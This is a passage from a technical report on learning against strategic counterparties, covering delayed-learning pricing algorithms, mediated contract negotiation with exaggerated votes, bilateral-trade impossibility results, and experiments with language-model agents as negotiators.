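to the counterparty today. If a lie costs more than this, the counterparty does better to answer honestly. It therefore always chooses an action whose immediate payoff is within $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ of the best available. A buyer might still refuse a price slightly below its value, or accept one slightly above it, but larger lies don't pay.

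Solving for $D$ gives the delays below, in rounds.

| Discount factor | Error of at most 0.1 | Error of at most 0.01 | Error of at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 917 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 11,508 | 13,809 |

Haghtalab and colleagues also give a simpler formula, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, which makes the delays for the two middle entries slightly longer, at 70 and 922 rounds. Greater accuracy adds relatively little to the delay, but a more patient counterparty adds much more, because the delay grows slightly faster than the counterparty's horizon.

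An algorithm that reacts at once has a delay of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula then allows an error of 9. The counterparty cannot lose more than 1 from any single answer, so this bound guarantees nothing. ST-CR, the cone-refinement algorithm, has a delay of 1 because each refusal can change its next offer.

### Searching with slightly wrong answers

For a buyer with a fixed value, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt binary search. The seller sets the price at the midpoint of the range of possible values, but discards only a quarter of the range after each answer instead of half. If the buyer refuses an opening price of 0.5, the seller rules out only values above 0.75, so a buyer with a value of 0.7 can refuse that price without permanently misleading the seller.

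After each question, until enough rounds have passed, the seller charges a low price that the buyer will almost certainly accept. This price starts at zero and rises as the range narrows, so the seller loses a lot of revenue in early waiting rounds but very little in later ones. Total regret is of order $\log T + T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$, so a longer game increases only the first term.

Haghtalab and colleagues call this way of waiting batching. A cruder way to delay any algorithm is to run $D$ separate copies in turn, so that each copy gets the answer to its last question $D$ rounds later. But if a search needs 50 questions and the delay is 1,000 rounds, the copies use 50,000 questions in total, and any of these might lose a sale. A batched search uses only 50 and sells at a safe price in between. Its regret is roughly the sum of the cost of learning and the cost of the buyer's patience, rather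 than their product.

A seller that uses batching can try several prices while it waits. When the buyer's value varies randomly, Haghtalab and colleagues have the seller rotate through all the prices that might still be best and drop a price once delayed results show that it earns less. Apart from smaller factors, regret grows as $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma$, and the seller would lose about $\sqrt{T}$ even against a greedy buyer.

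*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) improves on the fixed-value results by replacing the single price with a choice of two offers. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value lies between 0.5 and 0.75. It could let the buyer pay 0.531 for the good, or 0.375 for a 75% chance of getting it. A buyer with a value of 0.7 prefers the certain purchase, and one with a value of 0.6 prefers the lottery. The choice shows whether the value is above or below 0.625, just as a posted price of 0.625 would. The seller also earns 0.375 from the buyer with a value of 0.6, who would have refused the posted price. For goods that can be divided, the cheaper offer can be a smaller amount instead of a lottery.

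The seller keeps the same menu for a phase long enough that the buyer wouldn't gain from a false choice. The loss from each menu shrinks as the range narrows, so total regret is of order $T_\gamma$ no matter how long the game lasts. Zuo proves that no menu can improve on this rate.

| Algorithm for a fixed value | Growth of the seller's loss | What the seller must know |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$ | Number of rounds |
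| Penalised fast search | $T_\gamma\log T\log\log T$ | Number of rounds, upper limit on the discount factor |
| PRRFES | $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma\log\log T$ | Upper limit on the discount factor |
| Batched binary search | $\log T + T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$ | Number of rounds, discount factor |
| Two-item menus | $T_\gamma$ | Discount factor |

These rates leave out constant factors, which can matter more than the rates in games of ordinary length. With a value of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.99 and 10,000 rounds, the formula for penalised fast search guarantees only that the loss is below about 2,300, even with the best number of repetitions. A well-tuned Monotone loses 813.

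### Learning from an attacker

The same method works in the security games described earlier. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the defender should look for the strategy that leaves the attacker with the lowest possible payoff and wastes no protection on targets the attacker would ignore anyway. If the attacker answers honestly, each attack reveals a target that needs at least as much protection as it has now.

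When the defender can guard only one target at a time, the search is simple. The defender starts with no commitments and divides its time equally among all targets. It then commits to the current protection of whichever target the attacker chooses, divides the remaining time equally among all targets, and repeats.

In the earlier example, the first target is worth 3 to the attacker and the second is worth 1. The defender starts by guarding each target half the time, and an honest attacker chooses the first target. The defender then commits to guarding that target at least half the time and splits the remaining time equally between the two. This gives 75% for the first target and 25% for the second, which is already the best strategy.

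A delay can also remove the attacker's incentive to pretend that both targets are worth 1. If the attacker chooses the second target while the defender guards both equally, it gives up an expected gain of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything the attacker could gain after a delay of 33 rounds is worth less than 1 today (an original calculation), so this lie would leave it worse off.

With $n$ targets, the batched version has regret of order $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$, ignoring smaller factors. Haghtalab and colleagues also reduce the number of questions needed when attackers are honest, from about $n^3$ in earlier work to about $n$. The proof assumes that extra protection changes the attacker's payoff at a reasonably steady rate, and that no target is attractive only under a tiny range of strategies.

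The guarantees are much weaker for games without this structure. The general bound includes a factor of one over the volume of a ball that must fit inside the set of strategies the learner is looking for. With eleven actions and a radius of 0.1, that factor alone is about four billion.

### If the learner doesn't know how patient the counterparty is

A learner that underestimates the counterparty's patience loses its protection against lies. Suppose a seller chooses a delay of 66 rounds for a discount factor of 0.9, but the buyer's is actually 0.99. The possible future gain from a lie is then 51.5 instead of 0.01, so the guarantee no longer rules out profitable lies.

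Haghtalab and colleagues deal with this by running several searches at once, with delays of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. The search with a delay of 2 uses every second round, the next uses every fourth, and each keeps its own range of plausible answers. Lies may have distorted the ranges from searches with short delays, so the learner relies most on the slowest searches. It starts from their ranges and uses a faster search's range only if that range overlaps with those of all the slower searches.

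However, the first search with a long enough delay gets few rounds. If the required delay is 66, that search has a delay of 128 and gets one round in 128. In security games and fixed-value pricing, this multiplies the loss from the counterparty's patience by about $\log T$, which is 14 for a million rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this. When the buyer's value varies randomly, not knowing the discount factor makes little difference to the rate.

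### Promises, patience and long games

A delay protects the learner only if the counterparty believes in it. Like the earlier results, the method assumes that the learner publishes its algorithm and keeps to it. If the counterparty does not trust the learner to do so, the ratchet effect returns. A buyer who does not know about the delay may also refuse an acceptable price, mistakenly hoping for an immediate price cut. The seller would then learn from answers that are further from the truth than its search can tolerate.

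*Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) cites studies in which sellers who couldn't commit to a pricing policy earned less. Haghtalab and colleagues describe the delay as if a third party held back the answers. An auction platform could actually do this, but the buyer would have to trust the platform instead of the seller.

A learner can also build a reputation over time. In *Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2024), followers respond to an average of a leader's past strategies instead of its latest announcement. The leader can still learn, with regret that grows as the square root of the number of rounds multiplied by the length of the followers' memory. But the result covers only followers who are slow to trust, not deceptive ones, because it assumes that followers don't try to mislead anyone and that the leader already knows what each type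 of follower wants.

The counterparty must also be less patient than the learner, and Albert and colleagues point out that the results of Haghtalab and colleagues depend on this. Vanunts and Drutsa study a seller who knows how likely each buyer value is. If both sides discount the future equally, the No Learning Theorem applies, and a "big deal", in which the buyer either pays one large sum at the start for all the goods or gets nothing, earns as much as the best constant price. If the buyer is more patient than the seller, the big deal earns more than a constant price because the seller gets its money early. If the buyer is less patient, prices that respond to the buyer's answers can earn more than a constant price.

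Amin and colleagues justify this assumption with the example of advertisers who want to reach people soon after they visit a website, or around the release of a film. Haghtalab and colleagues add that a discount factor can represent the chance that a buyer will leave and be replaced by another from the same population. Both reasons are plausible for online advertising but apply less well to two firms that expect to trade with each other for years.

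Interest rates alone don't make a counterparty impatient enough. With 10% annual interest and one offer a day, the discount factor is about 0.9997. By this report's own calculation, an error of 0.01 would require a delay of 49,233 days, or 135 years.

Even with an impatient counterparty, the interaction has to be much longer than the delay. A delay of 66 rounds is useless in the fruit-trading study, where participants saw about 28 offers from ST-CR in a session, or on eBay, which allows each side three offers. An advertising exchange that sells the same buyer thousands of spaces a day can wait 917 rounds and still use what it has learned the same afternoon.

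### Trades that change what both sides own

In all these models, each round is a new copy of the same game. The seller has another good to sell, and an earlier purchase doesn't change what the next one is worth. When two sides trade several goods, each accepted trade changes what both sides hold, which changes the value of every later trade. Haghtalab and colleagues leave such cases open, giving a seller with limited stock as an example.

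The proof of the delay method compares a lie with an honest answer while keeping every other answer fixed. In pricing, this leaves the buyer's payoffs over the next $D-1$ rounds unchanged, but it can change the coffee drinker's later payoffs. The drinker gains 0.18 from its first swap of milk for coffee and 0.06 from its second, and would lose 0.06 from a third. If it lies by refusing one swap and then accepts the next two, replacing the lie with an honest acceptance and keeping the later answers would add the harmful third swap.

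Old answers also become less useful as the agents trade. If an agent's utility function is $\beta$-smooth (this $\beta$ is the limit on curvature, not the price step), $D$ trades of size $d$ can change its preference gradient by up to $\beta dD$. For the coffee drinker, with $\beta$ about 9.24, 66 trades of size 0.01 could change the gradient by 6.1, when it was only 1.98 at the start. To keep the change below 0.2, each trade would have to be smaller than about 0.0003 cups, and 66 of them would move only about a fiftieth of a cup in total. The offering agent could instead stop trading while it waits, but then neither side would gain anything during that time.

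A seller can avoid this choice by charging a safe price between questions. The nearest equivalent in ST-CR is to repeat an accepted trade, but that changes the holdings. The offering agent also can't run copies of its search in parallel, because they would all trade from the same holdings.

The delay method does fit if the holdings reset. Suppose two firms exchange surplus stock every week, starting each time with new stock of the same kind. The offering agent could fix all its offers before the week starts and use the answers only in a much later week. Each week would then be one round of a repeated game. But if the counterparty's discount factor is 0.9 per week, and its gains in a week lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 requires the offering agent to wait 66 weeks before using this week's answers.

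## Mediators and rules that make truthful answers pay

Slow learning protects a seller only from a less patient buyer, and only over a long series of sales. In a single negotiation, designers can instead change the rules under which the two sides answer. For example, they can add a mediator, a third party or program that proposes agreements and collects the parties' votes on them. Klein and colleagues tested several mediators in simulation and found that greedy voting led to poor contracts, and that the obvious remedy gave agents a reason to lie.

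### Why greed is individually best and jointly poor

Two agents negotiate a contract with 100 possible clauses, each of which is either in or out. This allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different contracts. The value of a clause depends on which other clauses are in the contract. Each agent has its own table $H$ with a random number between −1 and 1 for every pair of clauses, and its utility is

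$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} H_{ij}\,S_i S_j,$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if clause $i$ is in the contract and 0 if it isn't.

The mediator starts with a random contract and proposes to add or remove one randomly chosen clause. If both agents accept, the new contract becomes the starting point for the next change. If either refuses, the mediator returns to the last contract both accepted and tries another random change. Each run lasted 2,500 proposals, according to *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), a second account of the same experiments.

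The "hill-climbers" in these experiments follow the greedy rule. The other agents, "annealers", also accept some losses. An annealer accepts a change that would cost it $\Delta U$ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta U/T}.$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, falls during the negotiation, so an annealer gradually turns into a hill-climber.

Accepting losses helps because some clauses are valuable only together. Suppose each agent would lose 0.5 from either of two clauses alone but gain 1 from both (an original example). Hill-climbers reject whichever clause the mediator proposes first, so they never get the pair. An annealer accepts the first clause 61% of the time at a temperature of 1, but less than 1% of the time at 0.1. Greedy agents failed to trade a pair of goods one at a time for the same reason.

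The table gives each agent's utility as a share of the most it could get from any contract, and the agents' combined utility as a share of the highest possible total.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Combined utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climber | Hill-climber | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Hill-climber | Annealer | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Annealer | Annealer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

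These results form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither were selfish. Against a hill-climber, an agent gets about 0.73 by hill-climbing and 0.51 by annealing. Against an annealer, it gets 0.99 by hill-climbing and 0.84 by annealing. Two self-interested agents will therefore both hill-climb and get about 0.73 each, although they would each get 0.84 if both annealed.

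Two hill-climbers do badly because few changes to the contract help both. In one typical run, the mediator found only two contracts that improved on the last for both agents. An annealer paired with a hill-climber accepts almost anything while its temperature is high, so the hill-climber's votes move the contract towards the one it prefers.

### Trying to make the agents less greedy

Klein and colleagues argue that both agents would choose to anneal if each knew what the other was going to do. But agents can't rely on each other's promises, because a hill-climber gains by claiming to be an annealer. They can watch each other's votes instead, since annealers accept far more proposals. But this difference becomes clear only after several hundred proposals, and the agents settle 40% to 60% of the final combined utility in the first 100.

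Klein and colleagues tested a "tit-for-tat" agent, which begins as an annealer and switches to hill-climbing if the other agent turns out to be a hill-climber. The table shows the utility an agent gets with each strategy.

| Agent's own strategy | Against a hill-climber | Against an annealer | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Annealing | 180 | 550 | 550 |
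| Tit-for-tat | 340 | 550 | 550 |

Hill-climbing is no longer best against every opponent, because tit-for-tat agents do better with each other. But two hill-climbers still have no reason to change. By this report's own calculation from the table, an agent choosing between the two should pick tit-for-tat only if it thinks the other agent is at least 55% likely to do the same.

An annealer can also protect itself by starting at a lower temperature. With a starting temperature of 3, it no longer lost out to hill-climbers, but the combined utility was only slightly higher than with two hill-climbers. The agents had stopped making most of the concessions that led to good contracts.

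### Letting the mediator take the risks

In the next version, the agents stay greedy and the mediator does the annealing. The mediator sometimes continues from a contract that one or both agents have rejected, and does so less often as the negotiation goes on. The agents can then get past a bad intermediate contract without either having to vote for it.

With simple yes-or-no votes, the mediator did much worse than annealing agents. Klein and colleagues therefore let agents mark each vote as strong or weak. The mediator counts a strong accept as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2, and adds the two votes. It accepts the change if the sum is zero or more, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on the sum and the temperature.

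A strong accept can therefore override a weak reject. This lets the mediator make changes that help one agent a lot and hurt the other a little. Under the greedy rule, such changes would require a side payment. The agents' combined utility rose to about 99% of the highest possible total. Adding more levels of vote strength didn't raise it further.

The system works only if agents report the strength of their votes honestly. An agent that marks every vote as strong can override the other agent's weak rejections, but the other agent can't override its rejections even with a strong accept, because a strong accept and a strong reject add up to −1. Klein and colleagues found that this exaggeration brings back the prisoner's dilemma, as the middle column of the table shows.

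| Agent 1 and agent 2 | Utilities with the basic mediator | Utilities with a limit on overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| Agent 1 exaggerates, agent 2 is truthful | 0.93 and 0.66 | 0.78 and 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.79 and 0.79 |

With the basic mediator, exaggerating raises an agent's utility from 0.84 to 0.93 if the other agent is truthful, and from 0.66 to 0.81 if the other agent exaggerates. The agents' combined utility falls from 99% of the highest possible total when both are truthful to 93% when one exaggerates and 92% when both do.

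### Limiting the gap in overrides

Klein and colleagues first tried limiting the number of strong votes. The votes carried too little information when the limit was low, but a higher limit let an exaggerator save its strong votes until the end and then pull the contract towards its own interests. Requiring both agents to have the same total number of overrides didn't solve the problem either.

The successful rule prevented either agent from being more than three overrides ahead of the other at any point in the negotiation. As the right-hand column of the table shows, honesty is now the better strategy against both a truthful agent (0.84 to 0.78) and an exaggerator (0.81 to 0.79). If both agents are honest, their combined utility under this limit is still 98% of the highest possible total.

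Klein and colleagues compare the overrides to tokens that both agents have to spend at about the same rate. A truthful agent spends its tokens on changes it cares about, while an exaggerator wastes some on changes that hardly matter to it. Suppose the changes an agent likes are spread evenly in value from 0 to 1, and a truthful agent votes strongly only for the better half (another original example). The changes it wins with strong votes are then worth 0.75 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for an exaggerator.

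A truthful agent can override an exaggerator's strong rejection only when the mediator accepts a change with a negative score. The change scores −1 if the truthful agent votes strongly for it and −2 if it votes weakly for it. At a temperature of 0.5, the mediator accepts changes scoring −1 about seven times as often as those scoring −2, so the truthful agent spends most of its tokens on changes it strongly favors. The exaggerator's constant strong rejections also work against it, because once it has won three more overrides than the truthful agent, it can't win another until the truthful agent wins one.

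The simulations included agents that exaggerated all the time, at random or only near the end, and truthful agents did significantly better than exaggerators. But Klein and colleagues leave formal proofs to future work. They expect these proofs to need new techniques, because earlier results assume simpler utility functions.

The agents also lied only about how strong their preferences were. None of the strategies had an agent reject a change it preferred, which is what a patient buyer does when it refuses a good price. Because the simulation drew each agent's preferences at random, the two sides' interests were neither opposed nor identical, which left much more room for joint gains than haggling over a single price does.

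### Later experiments with exaggerating agents

In *The Effect of Grouping Issues in Multiple Interdependent Issues Negotiation*, Fujita, Ito and Klein (2011) returned to limiting strong votes. Their mediator splits a large contract into groups of related issues and negotiates each group separately. Combined utility fell when every agent exaggerated, but limiting each agent to 250 strong votes recovered part of the loss.

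This is compatible with the earlier finding that such limits fail, because Fujita and colleagues compared groups in which everyone was truthful with groups in which everyone exaggerated. Their results don't show whether a single exaggerator would gain at the expense of honest agents. The limit may have helped by restoring information lost to exaggeration. Each agent voted on about 500 proposals, so a limit of 250 forced roughly half of its votes to be weak, the same mix that honest agents used in the earlier study.

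Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues did test a single liar, but in a different kind of negotiation (*Addressing stability issues in mediated complex contract negotiations*, 2010). Each agent sends the mediator a set of bids. A bid describes a range of contracts the agent would accept and states how much they are worth to it. The mediator then looks for contracts that fall within at least one bid from every agent.

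In these tests, six agents negotiated over six issues, and the liar multiplied the stated value of its favourite bids by 10,000. Multiplying all its bids would not have helped, because the mediator compares each agent's bids only with that agent's other bids. By exaggerating a quarter or half of its bids, the liar could get about 1.5 times as much as it would have honestly. This worked only when the agents' preferences were moderately complicated. With simpler preferences, honest agents already did well, and with more complicated ones, exaggeration usually made the negotiation fail.

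The remedy that worked was for the mediator to rescale each agent's bids to a range it chose. Suppose an agent has bids worth 40, 30 and 20, and the range is 1 to 2 (an original example). If the agent is honest, its bids count as 2, 1.5 and 1. If it multiplies the first by 10,000, they count as 2, just over 1, and 1. With this range, the highest bid can never count for more than twice as much as the lowest. In the two cases where liars had gained the most, rescaling made their expected gain negligible. However, it also prevents an honest agent from telling the mediator that one contract is worth ten times as much to it as another.

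Agents could also gain without lying, by bidding only for narrow ranges of contracts that they liked very much. In one setting, a single selfish bidder earned twice as much as the others, but if everyone bid like this, the negotiation failed. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues largely removed this advantage by having the mediator apply its own balance between a bid's value and its chance of leading to a deal. But when all the agents were cooperative in that same setting, this change reduced their combined utility from 95% of the best possible to between 77% and 81%.

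### A limit that no bargaining rule can avoid

Even in the sale of a single good, no rule can make honesty pay and also guarantee every worthwhile deal, unless someone else covers the cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove this for one seller and one buyer who bargain over one indivisible good under the following conditions:

- Each side knows what the good is worth to it, but knows only how likely each possible value is for the other side.
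- The two values are independent. Each can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money and goods.
- Neither side takes part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads to a sale every time the good is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

The theorem covers every kind of procedure, including long exchanges of offers. As in the earlier proof about pricing algorithms, one can replace any such procedure with a program that asks both sides for their values and plays their best strategies for them, so it is enough to study rules under which both sides report their values honestly. Economists call this the revelation principle.

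A short calculation shows why the money runs out. Suppose the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are both equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a sale takes place whenever $v > c$. A buyer with value $v$ then gets the good with probability $v$. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount $\varepsilon$ could pretend to have the value $v$ and gain $\varepsilon v$ more than that buyer does. To keep it honest, the rule must leave it at least that much better off. Adding up these steps from 0, a buyer with value $v$ must expect to gain at least

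$$\int_0^v t\,dt = \frac{v^2}{2},$$

which is 1/6 on average. By the same argument, the seller must also gain 1/6 on average. But the sales themselves create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to add another 1/6.

In general, the smallest subsidy that would make full efficiency possible is

$$\int \big(1 - F_B(t)\big)\,F_S(t)\,dt,$$

where $F_B(t)$ and $F_S(t)$ are the probabilities that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are below $t$. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. The expression inside it is the probability that both sides would agree to a price of $t$. If both ranges are the same, the subsidy equals everything the two sides could expect to gain from trading.

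Whether full efficiency is possible depends on which values the buyer and seller might have. If the buyer's value is always above 6 and the seller's cost is always below 5, a fixed price of 5.5 always works. A fixed price can also work when there are gaps between the possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. At a price of 2, they trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. But if there is even a small chance of every value in between, full efficiency becomes impossible.

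### Splitting the difference

Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, there is no deal. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, honest bids would lead to every worthwhile sale, and each side would gain 1/12, or about 0.083, on average.

But honesty isn't the best strategy. By this report's own calculation, a buyer who faces an honest seller does best to bid two thirds of its value. This raises the buyer's average gain to 0.111 and cuts the seller's to 0.037. The seller has the same motive to ask for more than its cost.

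Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found a pair of strategies from which neither side would want to deviate. The buyer bids $\frac{2}{3}v + \frac{1}{12}$ and the seller asks for $\frac{2}{3}c + \frac{1}{4}$, so they trade only if

$$v \geq c + \frac{1}{4}.$$

For example, if the good is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, the buyer bids 0.48, the seller asks for 0.52, and they lose a surplus of 0.2. On average, the two sides together gain

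$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,dd = \frac{9}{64},$$

where $d$ is the difference between their values. This is 27/32, or about 84%, of the 1/6 that they could have gained. Almost 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones with the smallest surplus. Each side gains about 0.070, less than the 0.083 that both would get if both were honest, so split-the-difference bargaining is a dilemma much like the one over votes.

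Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other voluntary bargaining procedure has a higher expected total gain in this example. A better negotiating program or a cleverer mediator can't recover the missing 16% if both sides bargain in their own interest.

A fixed price that each side can only accept or refuse does somewhat worse, but it makes honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other does. At a price of 0.5, the sale happens a quarter of the time and the two sides get 75% of the possible gains (again an original calculation).

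A fixed price also does reasonably well under more general conditions. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that it can capture at least half of the possible gains if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost. Čopič and Ponsatí (2015), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, prove that the best rules that don't depend on what the traders know about each other give the same payoffs as fixed prices drawn at random.

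### Beyond a single good

Efficient trade can be easier to achieve when two sides trade more than one good. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two agents and two assets, with private values for each asset and for the pair. Whether full efficiency is possible depends on who owns the assets at the start and on whether they are complements (worth more together than separately) or substitutes (worth less together).

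| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent owns both | Impossible | Possible |
| Each agent owns one | Possible | Impossible |

The earlier example of two goods valuable only as a pair belongs in the top left cell, because agent 1 owned both. If the agents' values were private, no voluntary rule could guarantee a sale whenever agent 2 valued the pair more than agent 1 did. If each agent owned one good, either could be the buyer, and each would be willing to pay more to complete the pair than the other would lose by giving up a single good.

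In the top right cell, an owner may be better off with one asset than with two, so persuading it to take part costs less. In Figueroa and Skreta's model, this can happen even when the second asset is a burden, such as a patent with maintenance fees. "Possible" means that full efficiency can be achieved for some patterns of values, not all.

Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can also trade efficiently if the value of money to them depends on how much they have, and if their utility functions don't respond too strongly to their private information. A later version of the paper cites many studies in which trade comes close to full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

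Figueroa and Skreta also mention research in which linking many independent decisions achieves approximate efficiency. The limit on overrides is similar, since an agent that wins on one clause has fewer wins left for the others. But the clauses in Klein and colleagues' contracts aren't independent, so those results don't prove that the limit works.

### Trust, payments and checks

A mediator that is allowed to ignore votes could favour one side. Klein and colleagues point out that the limit on overrides reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so they designed a version without a mediator. The agents take turns proposing a change to one clause, and the other agent votes on it. If the change has a negative score, a roll of dice that both agents can see determines whether it goes through. Each agent starts with two tokens and has to give one to the other whenever it wins an override. An agent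 without tokens can't override.

This version also reached 99% of the highest possible total. It needed only about 200 proposals, because agents propose changes they like, while the mediator picks changes at random. Klein and colleagues don't report how well it works when agents exaggerate.

The table compares what the rules require. The shares of possible gains in the first two rows come from the simulated contracts, and those in the other rows come from the sale with evenly spread values, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

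| Rule | What the parties must trust | Money needed | Best strategy | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator with a limit on overrides | The mediator's vote counts and random choices | None | Honest votes, among the strategies tested | 98% |
| Tokens and dice | The dice | None | Unknown | 99% |
| Fixed price | That answers won't affect later prices | The price | Honest answers | 75% |
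| Splitting the difference | That neither side sees the other's bid first | The price | Shaded bids | 84% |
| Efficient trade with a subsidy | The outsider who pays | The price and a subsidy | Honest reports | 100% |

Software can check some of these things. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a checking layer for Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google introduced for messages between software agents with different owners. It specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages, but it doesn't ensure that their deals are efficient or their claims are honest.

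In this proposal, the designer writes the negotiation's rules in a form that a program can read. The rules might require every offer to carry the right turn number or forbid any change to the deadline. A program between the agents checks each message before delivering it. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the program delivers it with a warning.

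An auction can require each bidder to first send a code calculated from its bid and a secret random number. After bidding closes, each bidder reveals the bid and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code, so a bidder can't change its bid after seeing the others. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't gain by bidding more or less than the good is worth to it.

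Albayaydh and Zhao tested the system with two small language models, running 30 trials in each condition. In one task, two agents divided two goods that they valued differently, and an even split would have given them 75% of the highest possible total.

| Model | Rules | Deals reached | Average share of the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 68% |
| | Formal rules, no checks | 100% | 76% |
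| | Formal rules with checks | 100% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 71% |
| | Formal rules, no checks | 100% | 84% |
| | Formal rules with checks | 100% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from the formal rules. Checking the messages made the results less variable, especially for the smaller model, but hardly changed the average. The gap in the number of deals is also smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in a deal that their software had missed.

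In the auction, the good was worth 90 to one bidder, 65 to another and 40 to the third. The bidder who valued it at 90 won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B bid between 75 and 100 and hit 90 only once. These errors cost it nothing, because any bid above 65 would have won at the same price if the others bid honestly. But a bid of 75 would have lost a profitable purchase to a rival who valued the good at 80, and a bid of 100 would have led to a loss of 5 against a rival who valued it at 95.

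The checks couldn't have caught these errors. The code proves that a bidder hasn't changed its bid, but not that the bid matches what the good is worth to the bidder. Similarly, both sides could check a public record of votes to confirm that a mediator had kept to the limit on overrides, but the record wouldn't show whether an agent that voted strongly really cared about the change.

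## Language models as negotiators

Walmart already uses language-model agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). A language model reads and writes ordinary text, so an owner can describe a goal in a few sentences and leave the bargaining to the model. Nobody writes an acceptance rule for it, so only experiments can show whether it behaves like a greedy-rational counterparty. Most of the models tested below date from 2025 or the first half of 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones.

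### Refusing bad offers, and refusing good ones

Recent models follow half of the greedy rule well in ordinary bargaining, because they refuse nearly all offers that would leave them worse off.

Liang and Xu tested nine models in a supply-chain game. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. Demand averages either 40 or 80 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Both have instructions to refuse contracts that would lose them money. The table covers 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

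| Models | Negotiations ending in a loss-making contract | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 2.93 | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% | 2.75 | 91.0% |
| Theoretical benchmark | 0% | 1.25 | 100% |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that don't reason step by step before answering, accounted for nearly all the losses. In about four fifths of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

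Bergemann and colleagues found that language models rarely accepted a loss in 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods between o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In a third of these negotiations, no price could benefit both sides. Even then, the models accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of cases as buyers, and in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of cases as sellers.

Language models often hold out for better terms, contrary to the greedy-rational assumption. Liang and Xu compare them with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly after every offer. If the buyer proposes first, the two sides agree at once. If the seller proposes first, a buyer with high demand accepts, while a buyer with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts. On average, the models took more than twice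 as long to agree as in the equilibrium, and the strongest models took longest.

The averages don't show how many of the refused offers were profitable, but the seller that held out longer earned more. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out for 0.43 more rounds than the weaker GPT-5-mini did. It kept 65% of the surplus when selling to GPT-5-mini, for an average profit of $931. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini kept 48% and earned an average of $680.

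Bergemann and colleagues found that patience was linked to better results. Their most successful seller opened far above its cost and conceded gradually, while the buyer that conceded fastest got the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals. A strong model's refusal is therefore weak evidence that the offer was bad. An acceptance is better evidence that the offer was good, unless the other side has manipulated the model.

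### Patience as an instruction

In bargaining theory, an agent's patience reflects how much it actually loses by waiting, but a language model's owner can tell it how patient to be. Liang and Xu gave each model a discount factor for itself and one for its counterparty. These discount factors accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, although that was only about 14% of the total variation.

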